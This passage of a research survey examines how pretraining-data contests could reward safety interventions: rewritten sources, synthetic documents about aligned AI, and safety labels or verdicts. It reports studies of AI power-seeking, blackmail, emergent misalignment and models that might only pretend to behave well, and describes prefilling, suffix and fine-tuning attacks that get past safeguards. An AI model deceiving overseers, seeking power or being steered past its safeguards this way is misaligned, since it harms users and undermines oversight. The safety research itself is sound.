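Requiring a source identifier for each new document is easy, but an identifier is weak evidence that the document was rewritten from that source. The moral articles have identifiers and web addresses, yet some in a subset that someone republished as *moral education permissive* have little connection to the pages they cite. An article on privacy and digital citizenship cites the Wikipedia page on Philipp, Landgrave of Hesse. Another, on the ethics of collecting data, cites a US Forest Service page about wildlife and fish, which the scorers had apparently rated 4. A few articles stay closer to their sources, such as one that discusses forced labour and cites a page on the soap company Lever Brothers. The subset contains only 2.6% of the articles, chosen by the licence of the source site, so it can't show how common each kind is, but it shows that an entrant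 can meet the requirement with a document that is essentially new.

Identifiers still help limit how many versions an entrant makes of one page. Without a limit, an entrant could rewrite a single forum post into a thousand refusals.

Requiring a minimum overlap with the source can disqualify the wrong entrants. If a fifth of the five-word sequences in a new document must appear in its source, an honest paraphrase may share almost none and fail. An entrant who copies 400 words from the honeybee entry and appends 100 words about ants would pass easily. A limit on length at least restricts how much anyone can append, but it would also rule out the long conversation based on the short page about Duluth.

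Organisers would do better to check whether the source supports each sentence of the new version, which they must also do to count inserted text. A language model can do this, though not perfectly. In a test by Gisler and colleagues, a second judge rejected about 2% of the single-sentence paraphrases that the first had accepted. Errors are likely to be more common with whole documents. Faithful paraphrases can also carry hidden preferences, so organisers would need to examine the rewriter's behaviour as well as its texts.

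Published prompts let readers spot other problems. An entrant could write an essay on honest machines into the prompt and have the rewriter work it into every document, so the prompts should have a length limit too. Readers can also see how closely an entry follows the tests. The refusal prompt in Safety Pretraining lists eight kinds of harm, from harassment to privacy violations, all of which are among the ten categories in JailbreakBench, one of the four benchmarks that Maini and colleagues used to score their models. Using a benchmark's category names may be fair, but readers should know about it when they interpret the result.

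The most effective rule would be to require the same rewriting model for every entry. Entrants would submit a list of document identifiers and a prompt for each group of documents, and the organisers would run the model. Entrants could then insert a memorised article only through the prompt. The rewriter's own knowledge and values would still affect the text, but they would be the same for every entry. The model could be small. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues achieved with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, producing 2% of the training text at DataComp-LM's largest scale would take about 170 processor-hours, compared with 7,300 for the training run.

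This rule has a drawback, because a prompt that works well with one rewriter may work badly with another. Niklaus and colleagues found that one elaborate prompt needed a model with 4 billion parameters, while simpler prompts worked well with 1 billion. Safety rewriting may be even more demanding. Organisers could rerun the leading entries with a second rewriter to see whether the ranking holds.

A shared rewriter also allows a direct test of how much the source contributes. The organisers could run the same prompts on randomly chosen pages and train another model on the result. Let A₀ be the attack success rate without the rewritten text, A₁ the rate with it, and A₂ the rate when the sources are random. The source's share of the improvement is

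(A₂ − A₁) / (A₀ − A₁).

For the refusal dialogues in Safety Pretraining, A₀ was 33.6% and A₁ was 25.1%. Maini and colleagues did not measure A₂. If it were 27%, the harmful pages would account for about 22% of the improvement, and the prompt and the rewriter would account for the rest. If it were also 25.1%, the pages cited in the dialogues would have contributed nothing measurable, and organisers should treat the dialogues as inserted text.

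## Adding synthetic documents

Web text contains many stories about machines that turn on people and few about machines that are tempted to do so and refuse. A filter can remove the first kind but can't add the second, which entrants could write if they were allowed to insert documents. In the main test of this idea, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues added such documents as about 1% of the training text, and the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. But they generated the documents from the test questions, which DataComp-LM's rules would forbid.

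### Four models and two sets of questions

The study's hypothesis is that a model learns how AI systems behave from its training text, then behaves that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. If that text mostly describes AI systems as deceitful, the result may be "self-fulfilling misalignment".

To measure this, the team used 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting because it would give the AI more power, freedom or security. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. It based 2,671 "article" questions on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*, and the other 1,503 on ten chapters of a textbook. The team asked the models each question in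 eight versions, combining four layouts with both orders of the options, because small models often favour the first option.

Several language models then wrote documents about the article questions, but not the textbook questions. For each question, they produced an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and explain why the AI avoided the alternative. They total about 11 billion tokens.

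They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM text, followed by 50 billion in midtraining:

- The **unfiltered** model received the text as it was.
- For the **filtered** model, a blocklist removed most text about AI, including nearly all negative portrayals. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.
- The other two models received the unfiltered text plus about 1% **misaligned** or **aligned** documents. (These came on top of the ordinary text, so they slightly exceeded the budget.)

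All four then went through the same instruction tuning and preference optimization. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the post-trained columns, the prompt tells the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
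| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on article questions to 4.2%, but most of the extra benefit of filtering disappeared after post-training. An entrant who is allowed to add text therefore has little reason to also filter out discussion of AI.

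Adding misaligned documents made the base model slightly worse on article questions and no different on textbook questions, yet after post-training that model did better than both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away, which would fit the earlier finding that toxic forum posts made toxicity easier to suppress. This can't be the whole explanation, because models that received the misaligned documents only late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered model.

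Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the aligned-document model chose the misaligned action on 13.2% of article questions after post-training, a higher rate than before. The team attributes the increase to a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests, while the synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking.

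### Costs and limits

The aligned documents lowered the post-trained model's average on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense, but stayed at 62% on following instructions. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and adding the documents also reshuffled the rest of the data, so chance may account for part of the loss. A contest would still need to report capability alongside safety, because otherwise an entrant could lower the misalignment rate by making the model less capable.

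The improvement persisted after benign fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. In an early draft, the team had claimed that such fine-tuning makes models revert towards their pretraining behaviour, but they withdrew the claim when the pattern disappeared with more data.

The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. When the team fine-tuned all four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, they all became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture made a model consistently more resistant than the others.

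### Documents written from the exam

The aligned documents are based on 2,671 of the test questions, so an entry containing them would break DataComp-LM's rule on test data, even in the mixing track. The organisers might not notice, because decontamination programs usually search for copied wording, and a news article that retells a test scenario may share no sentence with it.

The textbook questions are the fairer evidence because they had no matching documents. The aligned documents lowered the base model's rate by 33.7 points on these questions and by 35.5 points on the article questions. Writing documents for particular questions therefore seems to have added very little to the reduction.

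However, the two sets of questions are quite similar. The same model wrote both in the same format, and both cover standard AI safety topics. Researchers who read the draft suspected that much of the effect came from this similarity. They pointed to two other sets of documents the team had tried, which were less similar to the test and worked much less well than the documents based on test questions. One set was classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and the other was stories about an invented kind of being that follows a list of good principles.

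The team replied that the stories are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI behaves as the other documents. That is plausible, but the final paper acknowledges that closeness to the test may be the main reason. The stories differ from the other documents in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Short, factual documents about situations unlike any in the test would be a better comparison.

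Anthropic's experience suggests that a model's test score can be misleading when its training data closely resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in invented workplace dilemmas. Training it on conversations that closely resembled the test lowered its misalignment rate on the test from 22% to about 1%, but did not improve its behaviour in a broader set of held-out audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, achieved a similar result on the test and also improved behaviour in the broader audits. Both sets were conversations rather than documents, but a contest that scores models on scenarios its entrants have already written about would run the same risk.

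Organisers could solve most of this by adapting the study's design. They could publish one set of questions for practice and keep another secret until submissions close. Entrants could then write documents about the practice questions without breaking any rule, and only the secret questions would count. A different author should write the secret set from different sources and include tasks in which the model acts instead of choosing between two options, so that the set is a harder test than the textbook questions were.

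### From curation to authorship

In a filtering track, all entrants choose from the same documents, and the one who chooses best wins. If entrants may also insert text, their scores depend on which model writes it and what instructions that model follows, as well as on the data-selection skill the contest was set up to measure.

The quality of the writing can matter a great deal. To produce the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each reply and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the trained model's misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. In a contest, an entrant with a better writing model, or more patience for revising its drafts, might beat one with a better idea.

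The point of view of inserted text can matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, in which an AI persona, guided by a constitution, reflects in the first person on the text so far. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. In experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, first-person comments made the model better at choosing answers that comply with the constitution. Third-person comments and plain summaries of the text left it close to an ordinary model on that test. Two entrants could therefore insert the same number of tokens in the same places and get very different results.

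Entrants must also choose which values to write about. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses the same general method to teach compassion for animals. If a contest tested only honesty towards developers, an entry like this would earn no credit for teaching compassion. Filtering contests have a similar problem, because someone must define harm, but an entrant who writes documents can promote any set of values in detail. Organisers would need to publish the values they intend to score, in enough detail for entrants to write about them.

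### Documents about a model's values

In 2026, several groups trained models on documents that explain a set of values, not just stories about good behaviour. Their results differ on how much of the effect remains after later training.

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary conversations. This lowered the rate of blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. The stories did not deal with blackmail or imitate the test, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic also trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. On tests unlike those examples, the combination beat fine-tuning alone at every dataset size from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

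OpenAI had less success with the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. It trained three models about the size of its o4-mini: one on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, one on the same number of tokens of misaligned documents, and one on neither. It then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason, without safety training. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had used, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents did as well as or better than the one trained on neither, and the model trained on misaligned documents did best on one benchmark. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three had similar average scores.

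Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents as well as different training. Anthropic's documents describe a whole character and the reasons behind it, while those OpenAI used mostly show an AI making one choice. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. A contest could test this by letting entrants submit both kinds of document and using the same training recipe for all of them.

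Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few fine-tuning examples can undo much of the effect of earlier training on a large amount of text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following it, so a contest that tested models only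 with questions about their values would have missed the change.

The same study tested whether documents can teach rules that never come up in fine-tuning. For two such rules, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The improvement shrank when the team replaced documents that showed an AI applying these rules with ones that only described it doing so. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise reasons over demonstrations, but they too got the best results from using both. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and worked mainly in one simple invented world, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

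The organisers' choice of post-training therefore matters more here than it would for a filter. The comments that Minder and colleagues added throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, but the benefit depended on post-training examples written in a matching style. With a standard set of conversations, the same entry might have appeared to fail. Organisers could let each entrant supply a small number of post-training examples, though they would then be judging a combination of two datasets. The improvement was also only about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small contest might reject a method that works well on larger models.

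### Objections to the approach

Tice and colleagues posted a draft online and answered some of the criticism with new experiments. Readers pointed out that the draft's best model combined a filter with aligned documents, so it was unclear how much each contributed. The team then trained a model on unfiltered text plus aligned documents, and this became the main result. Another reader argued that a model with no knowledge of AI misconduct would lack the context to recognise its own mistakes. The team agreed that developers shouldn't remove all discussion of AI, partly because models may need to understand the risks to help with safety research.

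A more basic worry is that adding good stories hides the early signs of misalignment without removing its dangerous form. A capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, whatever it has read about other AIs. The reply was that this is a separate and serious risk, but such experiments can help identify it. If a model still seeks power after developers remove the stories about power-seeking machines, imitation is a less likely explanation.

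Developers might also lose a useful warning sign. Today, a model that learns one bad habit often starts to misbehave in other, more obvious ways. A model with a strong expectation that AIs are good might learn the same habit and otherwise seem fine. The experiments on emergent misalignment are somewhat reassuring here, because the model trained on aligned documents still became broadly misaligned after learning to give bad advice. However, that result is also evidence against the documents' value as a protection.

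The hardest objection to test is that an AI that behaves well in a story may only be pretending. If so, the documents teach good behaviour under observation but nothing about motives. One participant in the discussion suggested stories set many years after the AI's release, in which it has had plenty of opportunities to betray people and hasn't. This would make pretence less plausible, but the stories would also be consistent with a patient enough deceiver. Multiple-choice questions can't distinguish a sincere AI from a deceptive one, so a contest that relied on them couldn't either.

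### Rules for inserted text

A **cap on the inserted share** keeps the contest from becoming one for fully synthetic datasets. Existing experiments suggest that the cap can be low. Even 0.1% of the token budget at DataComp-LM's largest scale would be enough for the 190 million tokens about the trading charter or the 41 million about a model specification, though both teams inserted their documents after pretraining, when the same number of tokens may have more effect. For a midtraining contest, a limit in tokens would be clearer than a percentage, because the stage can be any length and can consist entirely of synthetic documents, as OpenAI's did.

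The cap should count every repetition, or an entrant could write a small collection and train on it a hundred times. Organisers should also publish the share of documents that contain inserted text. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are a smaller intervention than the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* when measured in tokens, but they appear in a tenth of all the documents in the training set.

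With a **shared generator**, like the shared rewriter suggested for pool documents, no entrant would benefit from having access to a better writing model. Entrants would submit a specification and prompts of limited length, and the organisers would generate the documents. By the same estimate as for rewriting, a 32-billion-parameter generator that writes 1% of the training tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5% of the training compute, not counting prompts, reasoning or rejected drafts.

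The generator's built-in assumptions about good behaviour would influence every entry, so the organisers should also run it with a one-sentence instruction to write about well-behaved AIs, as a baseline. If an elaborate specification does no better than that sentence, its author has contributed little. A second division could accept documents written by any person or model, for entrants who want to test the writing itself.

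Entrants should **disclose** the specification, the prompts, the generator, and any test material they consulted. They should normally release the documents too. Because Tice and colleagues had published their documents, OpenAI could repeat the experiment on its own model.

The most informative addition would be a neutral-document control. A model might improve because the documents show good behaviour, or because they make it more familiar with AI safety as a subject. OpenAI raised the second possibility after both sets of documents helped in conversations, but its comparison model had received no extra training. Baines and colleagues trained their control model on the same amount of unrelated text, which controls for the extra training but not for the subject matter. A better control would use documents from the same generator, with the same formats and dilemmas, but end them before the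 AI makes its choice.

As in the test of rewritten pages, organisers could divide the gap between the neutral and aligned models by the whole improvement to find what share of it depends on showing good behaviour. Tice and colleagues had no neutral documents, but their misaligned ones can serve as a rough substitute. On the textbook questions after post-training, the share is (14.5 − 7.1) / (31.3 − 7.1), or about 31%. The rest of the improvement also appeared in a model trained on documents about AIs doing the opposite. For the base models, the share is at least 100%, because the misaligned documents brought no improvement. Organisers would therefore have to train the control model through the whole recipe and score it at the same stages as the entries.

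## Labelling text with control tokens

An entrant who labels harmful text instead of removing it usually needs other changes too, such as a new token in the vocabulary, matching labels in post-training, or a different way of generating answers. A contest that rules out these changes may allow labels in the text but prevent anyone from using them.

### Learning text given its label

A language model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

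p(xₜ | context) = Σ_f p(xₜ | context, f) · p(f | context),

where f is the kind of text. Suppose a prompt begins "The quickest way into a locked car is", and the model thinks the text is 80% likely to come from a thieves' forum and 20% likely to come from a motoring club. If the next word is "wedge" 10% of the time on the forum and 1% of the time in the club's advice, the model gives "wedge" a probability of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 8.2%. With a label that identifies the text as harmless, the probability falls to 1%. Without a label, whoever writes the prompt controls the guess. With one, the model's operator has a say too.

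Conditional training teaches a model to use such labels. In the best-known early study, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences, or into lines for computer code. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and the team put a "good" token before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. For segments s₁, …, sₙ with labels c₁, …, cₙ, training maximises

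log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ).

To use the model, the operator starts with the good label and samples from p(· | c₁ = good). Because the model also learns to predict labels, it could produce the bad label halfway through an answer and continue in that style. For tests on toxicity and personal data, the team prevented this by setting the probability of both labels to zero during generation. They also left 1% of the training sentences unlabelled, which made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

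### Labels, filters and altered losses

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering and with three changes to the training objective. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens for three separate goals: less toxic text, less personal information, and Python code that follows a style guide.

| Method | How it treats low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
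| Conditional training | Labels it | Among the best trade-offs between behaviour and ability for all three goals |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Well-behaved models, but the largest loss of ability for two of the goals |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model away from it | A large improvement on toxicity, small ones elsewhere |
| Reward weighting (two versions) | Gives it less weight in training | Small improvements and reduced ability |

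Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It is the only one of these methods that works mainly by changing the text. The methods in the last two rows of the table require a different loss, so a contest with a fixed training recipe would exclude them.

The comparison with filtering is somewhat uneven because the filter judged whole documents, while the labels applied to single sentences. If a long article contained one insult, the filter had to keep or drop the whole article, but the model trained on labelled text could still learn from the other sentences under the good label. Rathi and Radford's later work on filtering single tokens suggests that a filter working on smaller pieces of text would have reduced the model's abilities less. Some of labelling's advantage may therefore come from judging smaller pieces of text rather than from the labels themselves.

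Labels did not make the models safe against a determined attacker. Another language model searched for prompts that produced bad output, and over ten rounds the models' output kept getting worse with no clear plateau, whichever training method the team had used.

Labels helped more when they were used from the start of training. A model trained this way scored 0.0013 for leaking personal data, against 0.0018 for one that got labels only in the second half. Adding the two tokens to an existing model also temporarily worsened its behaviour and ability, noticeably so for the first 100 million tokens. This matters in a midtraining contest because the whole stage might not be much longer.

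### Tags scattered through harmful text

The harmfulness tag that Maini and colleagues added to their rewritten corpus is a single new token that doesn't have to come before the text it describes. Its name indicates potentially unsafe content. In each passage that their scorers rated unsafe, the team inserted the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe passages never contained it. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% led to the lowest attack success rate.

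Since the positions are random, the model can predict the tag only by recognising harmful text. If it estimates that a passage has probability q of being harmful, it should assign the tag a probability of about 0.05 · q at the next position. An operator can read this probability while the model writes, without letting the tag appear in the answer.

SafeBeam, the team's decoding method, does this automatically. It is a version of beam search, in which a program develops several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the k most probable. For each new token, SafeBeam takes four steps:

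1. It extends each of the k candidates with N likely next tokens.
2. For every extension, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the extensions with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the other half, it keeps the k most probable texts.

Because the rule is relative, SafeBeam keeps half of the candidates even if all of them are harmful, and discards half even if all are harmless. It also needs about k · N evaluations of the model for each new token, compared with k for ordinary beam search, so a contest that measured the computation needed to use a model would have to count the extra evaluations.

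Maini and colleagues also tested adding tags only after pretraining. After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model pretrained with tags and about 30% of the time against a model trained with tags only during instruction tuning. They conclude that late tagging is brittle.

However, the two models differed in more than their tags. The one with 30% had trained on ordinary web text, while the one with 8% had also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The earlier ablation of that rewriting provides fairer baselines. Without tags, the rate was 38.8% for raw web text and 20.0% for the full rewritten mixture. Late tags therefore removed about 9 points, or a quarter of the successful attacks, and early tags removed about 12 points, or more than half. Early tagging still looks better, but by much less than the comparison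 of 8% with 30% suggests. The missing experiment is a model that trains on raw web text with tags from the start, which would be an easy entry for a contest to include. (When during pretraining the tags should begin is a question about ordering.)

The model pretrained with tags still needed tagged examples during instruction tuning to keep interpreting the tags correctly, so the team added tags to 10% of the answers taken from one of its safety datasets.

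### A verdict after every hundred words

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues put the label after the text, so the model practises judging what it has just written. They call the method Safety Reflection Pretraining. A program divides each document into segments of up to 100 words, splitting a sentence only if it exceeds that limit. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, then labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence. The program inserts this verdict after the segment, between an opening and a closing mark. If the verdict is unsafe, the program also adds an end-of-text symbol after it, which teaches the model to stop there.

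For the forum post on car theft, the model would read the first part of the instructions, then a verdict that they concern a non-violent illegal act, then the end symbol. When the trained model begins to write similar instructions, it should produce the same verdict and stop. Post-training has to follow the same format, so the team adds a verdict on the user's request at the start of each example answer and further verdicts throughout the answer.

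They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without verdicts at each stage. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string of odd words that, when added to the request, makes the model comply.

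| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack, first test set | Suffix attack, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Using verdicts only in pretraining did not help, or made things worse, after ordinary post-training. Using them only in post-training achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement against prefilling, and adding them to pretraining as well more than halved the number of attacks that still succeeded. A contest with a fixed, ordinary post-training stage would produce only the first two rows, and its organisers would wrongly conclude that the method fails.

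They might reach the opposite conclusion by testing base models. Before post-training, the attack success rate on harmful text completions was 2.9% with verdicts and 9.9% without them.

Pretraining with verdicts also made the model better at judging whether responses were safe. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, though its precision was lower, at 95% compared with 98%. General ability hardly changed, averaging 46.8% on six tests compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model.

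In smaller models, with 360 million parameters, the spacing of the verdicts affected how often prefilling attacks succeeded. The success rate was 21% with a verdict every 100 words, 27% at every 200 words, 39% at every 300 and 33% at every 1,000. When verdicts are farther apart, an attacker who gets past one has more room before the next.

Li and colleagues also attacked SafeLM, the finished model from *Safety Pretraining*, and found that it complied with 61% of harmful requests under prefilling. They report that it also refused harmless requests, including one for a diaper advertisement, though Maini and colleagues had found no increase in needless refusals on a different test. SafeLM had trained on six times as many tokens and gone through different post-training, so this comparison can't establish that verdicts are better than tags.

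### When the provider loses control

The strongest results for Safety Reflection Pretraining depend on a company keeping the model on its own servers and letting customers fine-tune it only through a service. As precautions, the company can then mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and change the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each conversation, so that every answer begins with the opening mark of a verdict.

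With both precautions, no attacks succeeded after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, and 7% succeeded after adversarial fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers. The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed the precautions.

| Fine-tuning data | Provider in control | Provider not in control |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Adversarial | 7.00% | 79.50% |

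The customer's data contains no verdicts, so the model gradually stops producing them, and an unsafe answer then continues to the end. The team tried adding to each verdict a short hint about how the text would continue. These hints made prefilling attacks even less successful, but 33.5% of attacks succeeded after benign fine-tuning without the precautions.

This is a serious limitation for open models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it on any data and change the template. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning because they lacked the hazardous knowledge, whereas a labelled model has usually learned the harmful material and relies on learned behaviour to avoid using it. Organisers should therefore decide which situation to test. If the score includes benign fine-tuning, they must say whether entrants may add a few examples to the fine-tuning data or change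 the template.

### Labels that name the source

Several groups have labelled web pages with their source, topic or quality rather than their safety, mainly to make models more capable. Their experiments show when labels help a model that later has to work without them.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each document. They excluded this line from the loss and removed it from the text for the last 10% of training. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary models averaged 55.7% when trained on 160 billion tokens and 56.7% when trained on 240 billion.

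The final, unlabelled stage of training was essential. When every document had an address throughout training, the score without one fell to 50.3%. Replacing each address with a random string worked as well as keeping it, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents rather than from the meaning of the names.

The meaning does matter for steering. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when its text began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with that of the forum 4chan. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's output several times less toxic than the ordinary model's output without an address. The Wikipedia address also made the ordinary model less toxic, but by less. A contest that allows prefixes should therefore also test each one on an unlabelled model, or it may attribute an effect of the prefix to the labels.

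Other groups have found smaller or less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result, perhaps because they used different data and tests. When they put full web addresses on 90% of the text throughout training, the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.8% with five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, it rose only to 46.9%. Labels for quality or topic brought no clear benefit, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality and topic labels can speed up training if they are fine-grained enough, and that labels placed after the text can also help.

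Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial languages, where the grammar behind each text was known exactly. Half of the training texts came with labels that described the grammar. The models then had to complete texts correctly without any label. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, one trained with partial labels 7%, and one trained with full labels never. Given 25 tokens, the labelled models did as well as the unlabelled one or better. The labelled models had apparently become worse at working out the kind of text from little evidence.

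Nobody has shown that this happens with safety labels, and real language is very different from these grammars. But many harmful requests are only a sentence long. A model that has learned to rely on labels to recognise harmful text might be slower to detect harm in a short, unlabelled request. Organisers could check for this by testing labelled entries on short and long requests.

Topic labels were still good for steering in the experiments of Fan and colleagues. The team could also exaggerate a label's influence by computing the model's score for each possible next token twice, with the label and without it, and combining the two:

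score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ = 1 is the same as using the label normally, and the team used γ = 1.5 for a stronger effect. An evaluation program that accepts only one prompt and one set of scores can't use this method.

### The tokens that labels displace

Labels take up part of the token budget. If each segment has s tokens and its label has l, the labels' share of the training text is

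l / (s + l).

DataComp-LM's smallest scale has a budget of 8.2 billion tokens. An entrant at this scale might add a safety verdict to each 100-word segment, which has about 130 tokens. If the opening mark, the word "Safe" and the closing mark are one token each, the verdicts take up 3/133, or 2.3%, of the budget, which is 185 million tokens. But entrants can't add symbols to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer may split each mark into several tokens. If it splits each mark into three, a verdict has seven tokens, and the verdicts take up 7/137, or 5.1%, of the budget, displacing about 420 million tokens of ordinary text. The share is higher if segments are shorter than 100 words.

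Verdicts are repetitive, so the model learns to predict most of them quickly, and after that they take up space without teaching it much. Giving them zero weight in the loss doesn't free the space, because the model still has to process the tokens. Organisers should count labels towards the budget, like any inserted text.

A fixed vocabulary is a bigger problem for the harmfulness tag. A harmful passage of 1,000 tokens receives 50 tags. If the tokenizer splits the tag's long name into six pieces, the tags add 300 tokens, or 23% of the expanded passage. An entrant would do better to pick a short, rare word as the tag. Entrants may also not need to label everything, since Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

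Labelling the whole training set with one pass of Qwen3Guard takes about 12% of the compute needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by the same estimate used for rewriting. This figure excludes the compute for processing the classifier's instructions.

### What each method needs

The most ambitious recent method moves the labels out of the text. Castillo and colleagues divide each document into short segments and label each segment with features that a separate tool finds in an existing model's internal activations. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 such labels, each of which can mark a feature as present or absent. An encoder network processes the labels and passes the result to the part of the model that writes text. No information flows back, so a user's prompt can't overwrite the labels. The model also learns to predict the next segment's labels, so it can continue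 when the operator sets none. The team reports that the labels steer Mancelle-3B more strongly than prompts steer comparable open models, and that they keep working under hostile prompts that defeat the other methods.

The table compares what each of the five methods requires. Its last column assumes the DataComp-LM rules described earlier, with a fixed tokenizer, loss and evaluation program, and a global shuffle.

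| Method | New vocabulary | Changed loss or architecture | Matching post-training | Change when the model is used | What DataComp-LM would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training (Korbak and colleagues) | Two tokens | No | No | Good label first, both labels blocked | Labels as ordinary words, with no prefix or blocking |
| Harmfulness tags (Maini and colleagues) | One token | No | Tags in some safety examples | SafeBeam | Tags as ordinary words, which nobody monitors |
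| Safety verdicts (Li and colleagues) | Not essential | No | Verdicts in every answer | Stop after an unsafe verdict, plus a changed template after fine-tuning | Verdicts as ordinary words, in a base model only |
| Source labels (Gao and colleagues) | No | Label excluded from the loss | Not studied | None, or an address as a prefix | Most of the method |
| Separate label channel (Castillo and colleagues) | 844 labels | Both | Steered conversations | Labels set by the operator or the model | Nothing |

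Source labels are the least affected by the competition's rules. The shuffle would prevent an entrant from saving the unlabelled documents for the end of training, but Gao and colleagues also tried mixing in 10% unlabelled documents at random, and the model still averaged 56.4%. The entrant's model would also have to train on the addresses used as labels, which Gao and colleagues found slightly harmful in early experiments.

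Safety labels lose much more, because without the good label in front of a test question, the model could produce either kind of text and might behave much like a model trained on the same text without labels. Ordinary words are also weaker controls than special tokens. A provider can stop users from entering a special token, but anyone can type "bad" into a prompt, and the word appears in the rest of the pool with its usual meaning.

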